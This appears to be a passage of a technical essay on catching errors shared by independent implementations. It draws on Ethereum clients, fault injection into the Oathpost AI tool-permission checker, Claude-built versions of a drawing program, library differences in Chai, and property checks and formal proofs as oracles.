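Nobody knows how many errors all Ethereum clients share. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) could plant faults in the shared code of a smaller system, Oathpost, and count how many went unnoticed. Oathpost decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, such as web search. Two engines check each request against the operator's rules. One is a Python program, and the other is a set of hand-written rules for the existing program Open Policy Agent. If the engines disagree about which rules a request breaks, Oathpost refuses to decide.

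The two engines share some helper code, which interprets network addresses, file paths and the locations of values within a request. A mistake there can affect both engines, just as a mistake in a compiler's front end can affect two settings that share it. Shaw produced 350 faulty versions of the system, each with one small change, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal", and ran them on 1,539 test requests. Some requests had an expected result written by a person, but for most, the engines only had to agree.

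| Strongest sign of the fault | Faults in one engine | Faults in shared helper code |
|---|---|---|
| Engines disagreed about the rules | 177 | 51 |
| An engine reported an error | 4 | 5 |
| Engines differed only in how they rewrote a request | 7 | 0 |
| Only a written expectation failed | 0 | 5 |
| No test noticed the fault | 48 | 38 |
| Oathpost could not load the operator's rules | 0 | 8 |
| No result | 6 | 1 |
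| Total | 242 | 108 |

The engines disagreed for 73% of the faults in only one engine and 47% of those in shared helper code. A shared fault can still cause a disagreement, probably because the engines use the helpers differently. The Python engine calls them directly, while Open Policy Agent works from data the helpers prepared in advance, so a faulty helper may change one engine's answer but not the other's.

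For 43 of the shared faults, both engines ran without errors and agreed on every request. Checks against written expectations caught five of these. No test caught the other 38, but some may be harmless changes that never affect a decision. Comparing the two engines therefore missed between 5 and 43 real faults in the shared code, and the data don't allow a narrower estimate.

The 186 test cases supplied with Oathpost exposed 243 of the 350 faults, and 1,360 generated requests exposed only six more. The generated requests had no expected results, so they could not reveal a mistake on which the engines agreed.

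In normal use, Oathpost's comparator compares only which rules a request breaks, so it would also have missed the seven faults that changed how an engine rewrote a request, for example to remove a password.

Shaw built the system, wrote the tests and chose the faults, so another team could get quite different results. Small changes to working code also differ from misreadings of a specification, which usually affect a whole rule.

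### What disagreements reveal about a specification

When programmers interpret a vague specification differently, comparing their implementations exposes the ambiguity. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, relied on this while building five versions of a drawing program with Anthropic's Claude. The versions run on different platforms, but all read the same 23,000-line specification at startup. Claude wrote much of the remaining code separately for each version.

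One gap in the specification concerned colours described by hue, saturation and brightness. At zero saturation, every hue looks grey. Two versions reset the hue to zero there, so a user who dragged the saturation of a green down to zero and back up got red. Two others kept the green. Hickey added a rule that the program must remember the hue.

A similar problem arose with the four inks used in printing. At 100% black, the amounts of the other three inks no longer affect the colour on the screen. Three of four versions reset those amounts to zero, so users lost the original colour when they reduced the black again, while the fourth kept them. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong behaviour, but Hickey considered what a user would want and changed the specification accordingly.

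If all four versions had reset the inks, comparing them would have shown no difference. This could easily have happened, since Claude worked on all of them from one specification. Hickey also notes that the AI tends to pick one reading of a vague rule without mentioning the others. The gaps found therefore don't show how many remain.

However, Hickey did much of the comparison by hand, working through numbered steps in each version, and a person doing this can notice a result that is wrong in all of them. Comparing the second version with the first revealed most of the gaps. A third revealed some subtler ones, and later versions mainly confirmed earlier corrections.

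*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between 47 security libraries to find vulnerable applications. For example, one standard for login tokens allows a token to contain the key for checking its own signature. In 2018, one library trusted such keys by default, so an attacker could forge a token and include a matching key. The library followed the standard, but applications assumed it accepted only trusted keys.

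Chai's agents look for such differences and search for applications that rely on the stricter reading. They have found over 100 possible vulnerabilities in applications. But Chai depends on these differences, so it can't directly detect a flaw in the standard itself.

### Checks that need no second program

The main ways to find a shared error without a second program are to work out the correct answer by hand, check a property taken from the specification, or write a formal proof.

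| Check | Shared errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer worked out by hand | Any that change the output for that input | Those on other inputs, or a misreading by the person who works it out |
| Property from the specification | Any that break the property on a tested input | Wrong outputs that still satisfy the property |
| Formal proof | Any departure from the formal specification, on every input it covers | Mistakes in the formal specification or in code outside the proof |

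The two Geth bugs show how checking a property differs from checking a hand-worked answer. An ordinary transaction cannot create ether, and checking that property would have exposed the deletion bug even if every client had shared it. In the example above, 2 ether disappear with the first transaction and come back with the second, so the second transaction raises the total. The same check would miss the copying bug, which creates no ether. A hand-worked answer would expose that bug, because after a contract copies 50 and overwrites the original, the copy must still be 50. But somebody has to think of that case, while a fuzzer can check a property on millions of inputs.

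Yang and colleagues suggest using the specification as the oracle by writing an emulator that follows it. This would take a lot of engineering and slow down the tests. Whoever writes the emulator could also misread the same rule.

A property has to be specific enough to help. For example, an agent that checked the Launch Interceptor programs against their written specification could make the same geometry mistake that caused the circle fault.

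Formal proof covers far more inputs than any test, but Kamba and Sannai argue that translating a written specification into a form a computer can check is impractical for most projects, especially if the rules keep changing. The work may be getting easier, since AI agents have written proofs for a hundred GPU kernels. Developers can also combine proof with comparison. Shaw gives the example of Cedar, a language for access rules, whose developers run random inputs through both the working program and a model written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They can prove properties of this reference model, but comparing it with the program still covers only the inputs they try.

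Hand-worked answers, properties and proofs can all inherit a mistake from the specification. A hand-worked answer or a property based on the original EIP-6110 would have required the error that clients reported on Sepolia, and a proof would have confirmed that they always reported it. Ethereum's official tests for this rule, documented in the Ethereum Foundation's *Spec*, take their constants from EIP-6110, so a wrong constant there could affect both the clients and the tests. Even exact arithmetic, a good reference for database sums, returns a wrong answer if the specification gives the wrong formula.

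A tester can avoid sharing the misreading by starting from what the system is for. Someone who knows that a valid deposit should go through can test that without reading the rule. On Sepolia, the error appeared soon after the developers asked a colleague to send a deposit. Sending one on a private network with a copy of Sepolia's deposit contract could have exposed the error before the upgrade.
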